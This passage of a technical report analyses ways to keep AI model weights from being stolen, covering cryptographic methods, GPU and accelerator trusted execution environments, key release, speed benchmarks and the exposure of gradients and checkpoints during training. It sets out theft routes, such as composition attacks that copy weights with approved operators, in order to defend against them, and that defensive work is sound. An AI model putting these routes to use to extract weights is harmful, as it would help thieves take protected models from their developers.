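Three cryptographic methods could in principle protect the weights with mathematics instead of a sealed chip.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could encrypt the weights and give them to any server, which would produce encrypted answers without ever having readable weights. The key for decrypting the answers is small enough to keep in an HSM, but it would also decrypt the weights, so an intruder could send the HSM the encrypted weights and ask it to decrypt them. The HSM would need proof that it was decrypting a genuine answer. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe verifiable computing, a family of techniques for proving that a computation was done correctly. Current work often hides the user's data instead of the weights. *CipherGenome*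 (2026), for example, runs a 15.1-billion-parameter genome model on encrypted inputs, but its weights are public. Its encrypted arithmetic uses 48-bit numbers, and at that size Large 4's weights would grow from 1.05 TB to at least 6.3 TB. There is no established figure for how much encrypting the weights would slow a large language model. Batan Arachchige and colleagues say that cryptographic methods in general need a lot of computing or communication and require changes to the model.

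Multi-party computation splits a secret between servers. The weights W become two random-looking shares, W₁ and W₂, that add up to W, and a thief has to break into both servers to learn anything. When only the input x is secret, the servers can do each multiplication separately, because (x₁ + x₂)W = x₁W + x₂W. With secret weights, the product also contains x₁W₂ and x₂W₁, which neither server can compute alone. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) relies on public weights for this reason, and notes that secret weights would force the servers to communicate at every linear layer. The nonlinear steps need communication too. There is no standard slowdown figure here either, but the waiting time alone gives a rough idea. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer needs ten exchanges, and an exchange takes a millisecond. Each token then takes at least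 0.6 seconds, nearly 30 times as long as a user waited per token on the MiniMax server described earlier when it was handling 128 requests. With 64-bit shares, a common choice, each server would also need to store 8.4 TB for Large 4.

Program obfuscation would turn the model into a program that anyone could run but nobody could take apart. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can do this perfectly for every program. Much of the later research has aimed at a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation. Under it, if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This doesn't directly ensure that a model's weights stay hidden, and the known methods are too far from practical to give a meaningful slowdown figure for a language model. Even perfect obfuscation would fall short of an HSM, because a thief could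 copy the obfuscated program and run it anywhere.

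## Sealing the weights inside an AI accelerator

A developer that can't safely disguise its weights can run the whole model on an accelerator that has its own TEE. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU with a TEE in its Hopper generation. The company publishes little about how the protection works, and most of the firmware is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers, logging the calls its closed software made, and comparing the results with its patents. Their server had AMD processors and eight Hopper H100 GPUs, but its software let a protected virtual machine use only one of the GPUs.

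The design assumes that an attacker may control the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), watch and alter traffic between the processor and the GPU, install other firmware on the GPU, or unplug it. NVIDIA doesn't claim to stop an attacker from shutting the service down, or from opening the chip's package to probe the HBM.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes two ways to fit an accelerator with its own TEE into a larger system. In the first, only the accelerator can get the key to the weights, and the host passes along encrypted data. In the second, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. NVIDIA's GPUs work the second way, so the weights are unencrypted inside the CPU's TEE before they reach the GPU.

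### From the encrypted file to cleared memory

| Step | Where the weights are readable | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Nowhere, if no unencrypted copy remains | Anyone with both the file and its key |
| Virtual machine and GPU start | Nowhere yet | Nobody new |
| Attestation and key release | Nowhere yet, but the virtual machine now has the key | Whoever can change the key service's rules |
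| Decryption | The virtual machine's memory | Any privileged software in the virtual machine, or an attacker who breaks the processor's TEE |
| Transfer to the GPU | At both ends, but not on the link | The same, plus the GPU's firmware |
| Inference | The GPU's HBM | Any program the virtual machine runs on the GPU, the firmware, or someone who can probe the HBM |
| Clearing | The HBM, until the GPU overwrites it | The same |

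**Storage.** The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts that key with a second key, which stays in a key management service, usually backed by HSMs. The encrypted file can then be kept in ordinary cloud storage. AES-GCM, the usual cipher, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one operation, so Large 4's 1.05 TB of weights must be split into at least 16 pieces. A thief who copies the file can keep it for years in the hope that the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

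**The host starts a confidential virtual machine.** Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP isolates the machine from the host. The processor encrypts whatever the machine writes to the server's memory chips, using a temporary key unique to that machine. The program inside fetches the weights, decrypts them and runs the model. The program isn't secret, and the host can reverse-engineer it, so the developer must not put any keys in it.

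The GPU boots in stages, and each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage's firmware. In confidential mode, a firewall then blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from the protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read all 4.2 million four-byte fields in the register space. About 8% returned non-zero values with confidential mode off, compared with 1,042 fields (0.02%) with it on. NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of the registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the exposed ones matter.

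The virtual machine's driver and the GPU also agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it. Each key protects a particular kind of traffic, usually in one direction only.

**Attestation.** NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacturing. The GPU derives a second key from a secret stored in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, and uses this key to sign a report containing 64 measurement records. A verifier checks the GPU's certificates, asks NVIDIA's online service whether any have been revoked, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published values. The CPU produces separate evidence about the virtual machine.

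Gu and colleagues describe the program that checks the GPU as running inside the virtual machine. A key service that receives only the processor's report therefore relies on that program to reject a bad GPU. Fortanix's product removes this dependence by checking both the processor's and the GPU's reports before it releases the key.

**Key release.** The virtual machine sends the key service its attestation and a temporary public key. If the service accepts the attestation, it unwraps the data key and encrypts it with that public key, so only this virtual machine can decrypt it.

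The security of the weights depends heavily on who controls the key service. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. The service's HSMs would still be working correctly, because they would be following the new rules. A developer can run its own key service instead, but must then secure it and check attestations correctly. For SL4 and SL5, RAND's conditions effectively require the key service to run inside the TEE. However, a key that exists only in a running virtual machine is lost when the machine stops, and some current TEEs have no protected permanent storage for it.

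When a developer replaces a program to fix a bug, the key service's rules must also change to reject the old version. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation without forging anything, and exploit the bug.

The weights are first decrypted inside the virtual machine, which re-encrypts them with a session key and places them in a staging buffer that the host can read. A copy engine on the GPU fetches them, checks that they haven't been altered, and decrypts them into protected memory. The host sees only the encrypted data, its size, and the timing of the transfer.

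Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the channel that carries management commands, they found queue information that a host could read and change, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. They also found that the timing of some transfers depended on their size. They did not obtain any weights through these problems, which they reported to NVIDIA.

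Gu and colleagues were least certain about how weights are protected on their way to the GPU. Weights get there through CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform, and the CUDA software that handles them is closed-source. They saw this software collect the right encryption keys, but inferred the rest of the process from what it would need to do. They rated the security of this path as unknown.

During inference, the GPU computes with unencrypted weights in its protected memory. Once a compute engine has used that memory, the GPU blocks that engine from reading or writing anywhere else, so a program can't write weights directly to the host. Data leaves through the copy engines, which encrypt it for the virtual machine.

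NVIDIA's first multi-GPU mode for Hopper encrypted traffic to the CPU but left NVLink unencrypted for speed. This exposed activations that could help a thief reconstruct the weights. Blackwell encrypts NVLink too.

**Clearing.** When software frees protected memory, a security processor on the GPU overwrites it. A reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it again. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU checks signatures on the clearing commands but doesn't protect the completion signals it sends, so a host could tamper with them. The virtual machine should also erase its own copy of the weights once the GPU has them.

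Unlike an HSM's tamper response, this clearing happens only when software or a reset starts it.

### What the processor adds to the trusted base

NVIDIA's GPU protection can't work without a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine holds the weights before the GPU does, configures the GPU and has the session keys, so an attacker who breaks into it can get the weights without breaking into the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen works on security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX. Many of these flaws needed updates to firmware or to the processor's internal code, so the security of the weights would depend on those updates even if the GPU had no flaws.

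Trusted I/O, a newer technology, lets an approved GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link, which would remove the staging buffers and much of the software that handles them. Linux gained its first support for the link encryption in early 2026, but NVIDIA's drivers for Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers then. The processor would still have to be trusted under Trusted I/O, because the GPU would be reading from the processor's TEE.

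Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the program in the virtual machine small and general, so that one audited version can load many models. Every party should be able to read the program's source code and build exactly the same file from it. Otherwise, a compromised build server could add a hidden function, and the attestation would correctly identify the altered program.

Some accelerators have no TEE. The white paper describes attaching such a chip to the processor's TEE, either by letting only that TEE reach the chip or by treating the whole virtual machine as the protected region. Data then travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach isn't completely secure.

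Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, which is also the white paper's one example of an accelerator with its own TEE, so neither study shows how other accelerators compare. A buyer considering NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPUs, AMD's accelerators, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium should ask the manufacturer whether the chip can on its own block the host from accessing its memory, whether it checks the programs it runs, and which of its links it encrypts.

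### Leaving the host out

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that requires no trust in anything outside the accelerator chip, including the host processor. The researchers, from Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre accelerator with 32 GB of HBM and a small built-in HSM for its keys.

The developer and the user each set up a separate key with the accelerator, which proves its identity and firmware version in the process. The developer encrypts the weights and the operators (the accelerator's equivalent of GPU kernels). The host copies everything into the accelerator's memory and sends the command to run the model. The accelerator then does the following:

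1. It removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the input and the working data.
2. It checks that the host has queued the right operators in the right order.
3. It decrypts the model and the input, and runs the model.
4. It encrypts the output with the user's key.
5. It erases the input and gives the host access to the encrypted output.

The firmware enforces this order. It schedules decryption only after the chip's memory manager confirms that the host has lost access, and it reopens the output memory only after encryption has finished. A host that interrupts the process can stop the model from running but doesn't get readable weights.

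The host still chooses where to put the output, so it could choose the address of the weights and copy them when the accelerator reopened that memory. The memory manager prevents this by recording which memory it has already allocated and blocking output to it.

The host could also add a command that copies weights into the output. To detect this, Dhar and colleagues use message authentication codes (MACs), short checksums that only someone with the right key can compute.

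1. The developer computes S, a MAC of the three operators in order, using the key it shares with the chip, and sends S to the user.
2. The host chooses memory addresses for the operators and sends the list to the user.
3. The user computes P₁, a MAC of the address list, and P₂, a MAC of S, using the user's own key.
4. After locking out the host, the chip computes a MAC of the addresses in the actual queue and compares it with P₁.
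5. The chip decrypts the operators at those addresses, recomputes S and then P₂, and decrypts the weights only if the result matches.

P₁ shows that the queue uses the listed addresses, and P₂ shows that the developer's operators are at those addresses in the right order. An extra copy command would change the queue, so the chip would not run it.

In the published design, the MACs cover each operator's code and position, but not the addresses of the data it works on. The memory rules stop the host from reading the weights directly, but they may not stop a permitted operator from reading the wrong data and writing the result to the user's output. A host working with a dishonest user might exploit this. In their informal security analysis, Dhar and colleagues consider a malicious host, developer and user separately, but not a host and user working together.

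In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues extended their approach to training and described a rule that only the chip's task scheduler can change which memory the host may access. Their design serves one customer at a time because large language models fill an accelerator's memory anyway, and because the chip then doesn't need complicated machinery to keep customers apart. The host can't see the weights, but it can see the model's structure, which its software uses to prepare the work.

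Both designs ran language models with little slowdown, but the largest model had 13 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 would need at least 33 Ascend 910As just to hold its weights. The chips would have to authenticate one another and encrypt the activations they exchanged. Ascend-CC's single-chip design provides neither function.

Earlier designs also left the host out. Dhar and colleagues describe one for Graphcore's accelerator, in which a special compiler turns the whole model into an encrypted program in a secure environment. This design is close to an HSM's fixed set of functions. They judged it impractical for large models because it needs substantial hardware changes and doesn't support interactive AI software.

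### The SL5 requirements

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding target for these designs. Its first revision concentrates on measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. Accelerators need such planning because a missing hardware feature may have to wait for another generation of chips. The table compares the two designs with four of the standard's requirements.

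| Requirement | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Ascend-CC |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator controls its own memory isolation | Partly: the GPU blocks the host, but relies on the processor's TEE | Yes, in firmware |
| Encrypted links | To the processor on both, and between GPUs on Blackwell | To the host only |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | No: the threat model leaves out sophisticated physical attacks | None added, since the design uses existing hardware |
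| Only signed operators run | No: the GPU checks its firmware but accepts the virtual machine's programs | Yes: the chip checks the operators and their order |

Blackwell falls short on the first and last requirements because its memory isolation and its checks on code both depend on the processor's TEE. A developer can set up a virtual machine that submits only approved programs, but the GPU has no approved list of its own, so it would not block other programs if an attacker took over that machine.

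Ascend-CC does better on both of these, but it is a research prototype and adds no protection against physical attack. Enforcing the limits in firmware is also weaker than enforcing them in hardware, which is what RAND wanted at SL5. If the manufacturer signed faulty or malicious firmware, the accelerator would accept it. A developer can check the firmware version before sending its weights, but it has to know which versions to refuse.

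### When permitted operations add up to theft

Signing each operator doesn't prevent composition attacks, which use only permitted operations. For example, a model needs matrix multiplication for every token, so any list of approved operators must include it. If an attacker multiplies the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, by the weights W, the result is W itself. An approved copy operator can then move W to the output.

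HSMs have a smaller version of this problem. If an HSM lets the same key wrap other keys for export and decrypt ordinary data, those two permissions could together release a secret key, even though each looks reasonable. The HSM would decrypt the wrapped key as if it were ordinary data. Careful owners give each key only one of these roles, and the attributes described earlier help enforce the separation.

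An HSM has a smaller version of this problem because its interface is smaller. The PKCS #11 draft has nine functions for creating and moving keys, which allow 81 sequences of two calls or 729 of three. The attributes on each key add many more cases, but experts can study the dangerous combinations and write rules against them. By contrast, Asad and Grunseid's test launched about 181 kernels per step. If a model uses 20 different operators, they can fill 181 places in 20¹⁸¹ ways, a number with 236 digits. Nearly all of these sequences would be useless, but nobody could check them one by one.

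Current commercial accelerators have no defence of this kind, but Thiergart and colleagues name two promising remedies. One is to check the sequence of tasks, as Ascend-CC does. The developer approves the sequence its model needs, and the accelerator rejects everything else, so nobody has to decide which other sequences are dangerous. This suits software that sends the whole model to the accelerator at once. It is much weaker when software sends operators one at a time, because each sequence then contains only one operator. Serving software also varies its work with prompt length and the number of users, so the developer would have to approve every variant. The check should cover data addresses as well as operators, or a permitted sequence could still process the wrong data.

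The other remedy is to fuse many operators into a few large kernels and verify that no kernel or combination of kernels can leak the weights. A developer can do this without the chip manufacturer's help, although fusing makes the software harder to build and maintain. If one kernel takes token numbers and returns the next token, a caller can't feed an identity matrix into a layer or copy out an intermediate result. But on an NVIDIA GPU, software in the virtual machine would still have to ensure that only the fused kernels ran.

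Verifying that a program won't leak the weights is difficult. Gu and colleagues mention Honeycomb, a research system that analyses the code of GPU programs before allowing them to run, in order to isolate programs that don't trust each other. A rule that no information may flow from the weights to the output would reject every useful language model, because the answer has to depend on the weights. The verifier would need a narrower rule, such as allowing only one chosen token to leave at each step.

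The size of the output matters for the same reason. Ascend-CC returns the model's logits, the scores for every possible next token, encrypted for the user. With 131,072 possible tokens and two bytes per score, each step could carry 262 kB, compared with 17 bits if the accelerator chose the token itself. At the MiniMax server's speed of 6,042 tokens a second, an attacker who could replace the output with weights would need about 11 minutes to send all of Large 4 as logits, or 2.6 years as tokens. Choosing the token inside the accelerator would therefore be an easy and very effective improvement.

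### How near this comes to "never releases"

NVIDIA's GPU keeps the weights from everyone outside it except the virtual machine, which can use a copy engine to send them back and has the key to decrypt them. In HSM terms, the weights are like a sensitive but extractable key whose wrapping key is held by the customer's own server. This is useful protection against a cloud provider's administrators or an intruder on the host. It gives much less protection against someone who gets malicious code into the virtual machine, because the GPU will carry out that code's commands.

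Ascend-CC comes closer to protecting weights like a non-exportable key. The host has no command that returns the weights, and the chip checks the task before it decrypts them. However, the task check still has a gap, the output is wide, and there is no design for many chips. A developer could reduce the first two problems with better firmware and fused kernels, but protecting weights across dozens of chips needs encrypted links and shared attestation, and tamper response needs new hardware.

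## What sealed inference costs in speed

NVIDIA's confidential mode is the closest thing to sealed inference that a developer can buy for a large model, though it falls short of an HSM. Several teams have measured how much it slows a model down, with results ranging from almost no lost output to the loss of more than half of a server's output.

The most detailed benchmark is by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, a company with a commercial interest in the result. They ran each test twice on one host with eight B200s, using the same disks and GPUs, and changed only whether the GPUs and the virtual machine were in confidential mode. They also rebooted between runs, because a GPU left in a bad state by earlier work had once made a 2% loss look like 16%.

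### What the benchmark found

The table shows the loss in throughput, the total number of tokens per second the server produces for all users. Patched software includes changes that adapt it to confidential mode.

| Setup | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, unpatched SGLang, 8-billion-parameter model | 34% to 39% |
| One GPU, patched SGLang, 72-billion-parameter model | Under 1% with 1 to 32 requests at once; 6.5% in the worst of ten other tests |
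| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, 128 requests at once | 5.4% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of only 256 tokens | 14.4% |

The first two rows don't isolate the effect of the patches, because the patched test used a much larger model. A larger model takes longer to compute each token, so a fixed delay slows it by a smaller percentage. But Asad and Grunseid found that the patches cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the speed with confidential mode off. The patches therefore probably explain most of the difference between the two rows.

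The 1.5% and 3% figures are the most reliable because they come from repeated runs with 32 requests at once, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. Most of the other MiniMax results are single runs that could be off by about two percentage points either way. Two single runs at the same eight-GPU setting gave losses of 1.1% and 4.8%.

### Commands to the GPU

The arithmetic itself is hardly any slower. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300, a faster Blackwell GPU, at 99.8% of its normal speed. Yin and Wang work at Phala, another company that sells confidential computing. The GPU reads the weights from HBM unencrypted, so nearly all the delay comes from communication with the CPU and between GPUs.

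In Asad and Grunseid's test, launching a kernel took 3.45 microseconds (µs) with confidential mode off and 15.7 µs with it on, because the command has to travel to the GPU over an encrypted channel. The difference is about 12 µs. With vLLM's 185 or so launches per step, this gives:

185 launches × 12 µs = 2,220 µs, or about 2.2 milliseconds per step

A real run of a 9-billion-parameter model, with eight requests at once, came close to this. Confidential mode lengthened each step by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, so the server produced a third fewer tokens.

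The delay doesn't grow with the number of requests in a step, so it slows larger batches by a smaller percentage. With 128 requests at once, each MiniMax step took about 21 milliseconds, and adding 2.2 milliseconds would make it about 10% longer. However, 12 µs per launch is a minimum. When all eight GPUs were in one confidential group, each launch took about 31 µs, so 185 launches would take 5.7 milliseconds.

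Bundling the launches removes most of this slowdown. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made a step 2.4 times as long when the processor launched the kernels one by one, but only 4% longer when it replayed them as a single recorded bundle. Fusing kernels to prevent composition attacks also reduces the number of commands sent, so the safer design could well be faster than stock vLLM in confidential mode.

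Slower launches aren't the whole explanation, though. Yin and Wang's vLLM server already bundled its launches and still lost 26% of its throughput. They concluded that launches were not to blame and traced nearly all of the loss to about six small copies per step from the processor to the GPU, each of which took about 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found launches 3.5 times slower on the same type of GPU, which supports Asad and Grunseid. Probably both effects are real and their relative size depends on the software.

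Copying new tokens from the GPU back to the processor after each step also slows inference. Normally the processor prepares the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. In Asad and Grunseid's unpatched test, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%.

The main patch moves the waiting to a separate thread so the rest of the program can keep running. Yin and Wang also tried changing one setting to stop vLLM from trying to overlap the steps, which reduced the loss from 21% to 9%. Their version of the separate thread brought the server to 92% of its unprotected speed with 512 requests at once. They describe this as recovering up to 92% of the gap, but by their own figures it closed only about half.

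### Traffic between GPUs

Encryption also slows the transfer of activations between Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured bandwidth between four B200s at 11% to 18% below normal, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data. They report a 10% loss for the operation that adds up partial results in tensor parallelism, but they measured 156 GB/s against a normal 185 GB/s, which is a 16% loss. Short messages took 14.5 µs, compared with the normal 3.7 µs.

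This traffic is heaviest during prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt. During decode, when the model writes the answer, the GPUs exchange activations for only one new token per request at each step. A longer answer therefore spreads the prefill slowdown over more tokens. With 1,024-token prompts, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers, 10.1% for 512 and 7.0% for 1,024.

Lower bandwidth probably can't account for all of the 14.4% drop in throughput. A server that produces 14.4% fewer tokens per second takes 17% longer to finish the same work. Even if every transfer lost the full 18% of bandwidth and so took 22% longer, the GPUs would have to spend three-quarters of the run exchanging data to make the run 17% longer.

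Sealed inference would probably also add fixed delays. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode adds 10 to 15 µs to each exchange between Blackwell GPUs. It adds nearly as much on Hopper, 9 to 13 µs, even though Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted, so encryption can't be the main cause. They suspect the GPU's closed firmware, and if they are right, only NVIDIA can fix the problem. Blackwell's confidential mode also stops the switch between the GPUs from adding up their partial results, because the switch is outside the protected boundary, so the GPUs have to add them up themselves.

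A developer can reduce the traffic by spreading each copy of a model over fewer GPUs. Four B200s running MiniMax-M2.7 lost half as much as eight, and produced 94% as many tokens. Another option is to put whole experts on different GPUs without splitting the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to the others. A 397-billion-parameter model arranged this way lost 11.1% with prompts of 4,000 tokens but only 1.9% with 32,000. When Asad and Grunseid split MiniMax's attention layers across GPUs, the loss instead rose from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts grew. (Training, in which GPUs exchange much more data, lost 10% to 13%.)

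### How other measurements compare

NVIDIA's own *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives similar losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for the same 397-billion-parameter model on B300s with patched SGLang, so the advertised 98% of normal speed is at the better end of that range. NVIDIA ran the unprotected baseline without an optional SGLang feature that speeds up traffic between GPUs, and the loss might have been larger against a fully tuned baseline.

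Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference. They found that confidential mode raised the time per token by as little as 1% with software tuned for it. With stock vLLM, the increase was about 30% on busy servers and more than 100% on servers with few users. Their most relevant test for a model like Large 4 ran Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, on eight B300s with stock vLLM. The time per token rose by 118% with a single request and by 49% with 32 long ones.

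Speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, normally saves time, but it needs more communication between the processor and the GPU. In tests on a single Blackwell GPU, it roughly tripled the overhead of confidential mode, to about 70%.

All these Blackwell figures come from companies that sell confidential computing, although Tinfoil and Phala published unflattering results as well as good ones. Teams with less stake in the outcome have tested the older Hopper GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses of 4% to 8% on H100s, which shrank as batches and prompts grew. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on one H100. They calculated these gaps as a share of the slower, confidential speed, and the losses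 are 15% and 17% of the unprotected speed. The researchers recommend reserving 15% to 25% more capacity.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest losses on Hopper, 35% to 63% on an H200. The test was close to a worst case, with an 8-billion-parameter model and prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. It also used a much older version of NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM serving software than Verma and Drean used when they measured 1%.

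### Loading the weights

Encryption itself slows the server most at startup, when the whole model has to cross the link from the processor to the GPUs. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 takes up 1.05 TB, or about 131 GB for each of eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid report encrypted speeds of about 10 GB a second in a test of transfer sizes and 3.5 GB a second in a direct comparison with unencrypted transfer, which reached 51.6 GB a second. They don't explain why the two encrypted speeds differ.

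| Speed of each GPU's link | Time to load Large 4 |
|---|---|
| 51.6 GB a second, unencrypted | 2.5 seconds |
| 10 GB a second, encrypted | 13 seconds |
| 3.5 GB a second, encrypted | 38 seconds |

These times assume that all eight links run at full speed together and that the decrypted weights are already in the virtual machine's memory. Decrypting the stored file takes about 75 more seconds on one processor core, or under 10 on eight cores.

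Poor software can make loading much slower. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 63 GB model into one GPU with vLLM's default method, and 8.4 seconds with their own. Both runs used confidential mode, so the 34-fold difference comes from the loading method, not from confidential mode as they claim. At the default method's speed, Large 4 would take about ten minutes to load even with all eight GPUs loading at once. That delay matters little for a server that runs for weeks, but it matters to a developer that has to replace a failed server quickly or add capacity when demand rises.

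### Costs outside the benchmark

Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation, traffic between servers, or services that run prefill and decode on separate machines. Attestation is the least worrying of these because it normally happens only once, at startup. Schambach and colleagues timed it at about 1.2 seconds for a virtual machine and its GPU, but their verifier ran on the same host and skipped some checks, so a remote one would probably take longer.

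Traffic between servers is a bigger gap. Network cards can normally read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this. Data has to go from the first GPU to its server's CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the second GPU, so it crosses a slow encrypted link twice. A service that splits prefill from decode has to move each conversation's KV cache this way. For a 1.2 GB cache, the two crossings would take about a quarter of a second at 10 GB a second, before counting the network. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) reports a loss of at most 6.7% for a split system, including the overhead of its own security feature, but its tests ran on a single H100 machine and don't show what happens between servers.

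Confidential mode also restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers. Serving software that times several versions of a kernel to find the fastest can therefore get meaningless readings and choose a slow one, unless a patch makes it use another clock. Asad and Grunseid could time individual kernel launches only in a debug mode that itself slowed the GPU. Confidential mode reserves only 700 MB on each B200, less than 0.4% of its usable memory, and doesn't increase power draw.

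### Is speed still a serious objection?

Speed isn't a reasonable objection to sealed inference for a developer that runs patched software on busy servers. A 3% loss of speed means buying about 3% more hardware. Even if hardware accounted for all of Mistral's $2.10 price for a million output tokens, that would add only about 6 cents. On unpatched software, a 39% loss would add about $1.34, but a company that can train a frontier model can also patch its serving software. Speed remains a reasonable objection for services that need the fastest possible reply to a single user, and nobody has ruled it out for models that have to run across several servers.

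The slowdown is also small because NVIDIA's protection leaves out some safeguards, most importantly encryption of the weights in HBM. A processor core can decrypt at most about 14 GB a second, so it would take about 350 cores to supply the 4.9 TB a second that Large 4 needs to give one user 100 tokens a second. The accelerator would need dedicated decryption circuits beside its memory, which a software patch can't add.

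## Sealing weights while the model is still being trained

During inference, accelerators only read the weights, so a sealed device could load them once and never write them out. During training, accelerators rewrite every weight at every step, thousands of chips exchange data about the changes, and the developer regularly saves copies in case a machine fails. An HSM doesn't need to do any of this, because it generates a key once and never changes it.

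### A secret that keeps changing

One step of training works like this:

1. The accelerators run the model on a batch of text and measure its error.
2. They work backwards through the layers to compute the gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the error.
3. If several copies of the model are training on different text, the accelerators add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same change.
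4. A program called the optimiser updates the weights.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient squared. With typical settings, and leaving out a correction that matters mainly early in training, the update is:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

Here η sets the size of the step, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The developer needs w, m and v to resume training after a failure, so a saved copy, called a checkpoint, contains three numbers per weight. For a model the size of Large 4, with all three stored at 32 bits, that comes to:

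1.05 trillion × 3 × 4 bytes = 12.6 TB

Just holding this much data takes at least 69 B200s, before counting the gradients and activations.

A developer can check finished weights against a fingerprint recorded in advance, but nobody knows the right fingerprint for weights that are still being trained, so the developer has to trust the training code. A training device also needs a command to write the weights out, if only in encrypted form, so it can't treat them as non-extractable.

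### What gradients and checkpoints give away

Gradients can be as sensitive as the weights. An eavesdropper who knows the starting weights and the optimiser's settings, and records the summed gradients at every step, can use the equations above to calculate each later version of the model, apart from small rounding differences. The starting weights are public when a company fine-tunes an open model. When a developer trains from scratch, the starting weights usually come from a random number generator, so the eavesdropper would need its seed and the code.

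Gradients can also reveal training data. For a layer that computes y = Wx, the gradient of W from a single input is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output. Every row of that gradient is a multiple of x, so it reveals the layer's input except for its scale. Summing gradients from many inputs makes recovery harder but not necessarily impossible.

Checkpoints are a more obvious target. A full checkpoint is 12.6 TB, but a thief who only wants to run the model can ignore the optimizer values m and v, which leaves 4.2 TB, and round the weights to one byte each, which leaves 1.05 TB. The checkpoint's size therefore protects it no better than the finished model's size does. A thief who takes all 12.6 TB can also continue the training. A checkpoint from the last days of a run is probably almost as useful as the final model.

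Encrypting a checkpoint needn't take long. If 72 B200s each sent their share over the encrypted link at 10 GB a second, the transfer would take about 18 seconds. Managing the key is harder, because the checkpoint must remain readable if the machine that wrote it fails. Other machines must be able to get the key, so RAND's goal of keeping it only inside one TEE can't be met.

### Training costs on one server

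According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, confidential mode on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs protects training data and fine-tuning datasets, among other things. Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential mode slows a server with eight B200s.

| Model and number format | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 1.13 times |
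| 41 billion parameters, FP8 (8-bit) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 1.24 times |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 1.11 times |

The researchers attribute the 10% to 13% loss given earlier entirely to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. A 13% increase in the training bill would have added about $10 million to the $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4, and up to $26 million to the cost of Gemini Ultra.

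Their explanation of the FP8 result is less convincing. They argue that FP8 shortens each step, so encrypted traffic takes up a larger share of it. But in their test, FP8 was slower than the 16-bit format even without protection. Lower bandwidth also can't explain the whole slowdown. It would add only about 22% to a step spent entirely on exchanging data, and the FP8 step became 24% longer. This kind of FP8 training may also require the GPUs to exchange many small messages to agree on number ranges, and confidential mode slows small messages the most. In any case, a developer has little reason to choose FP8 here.

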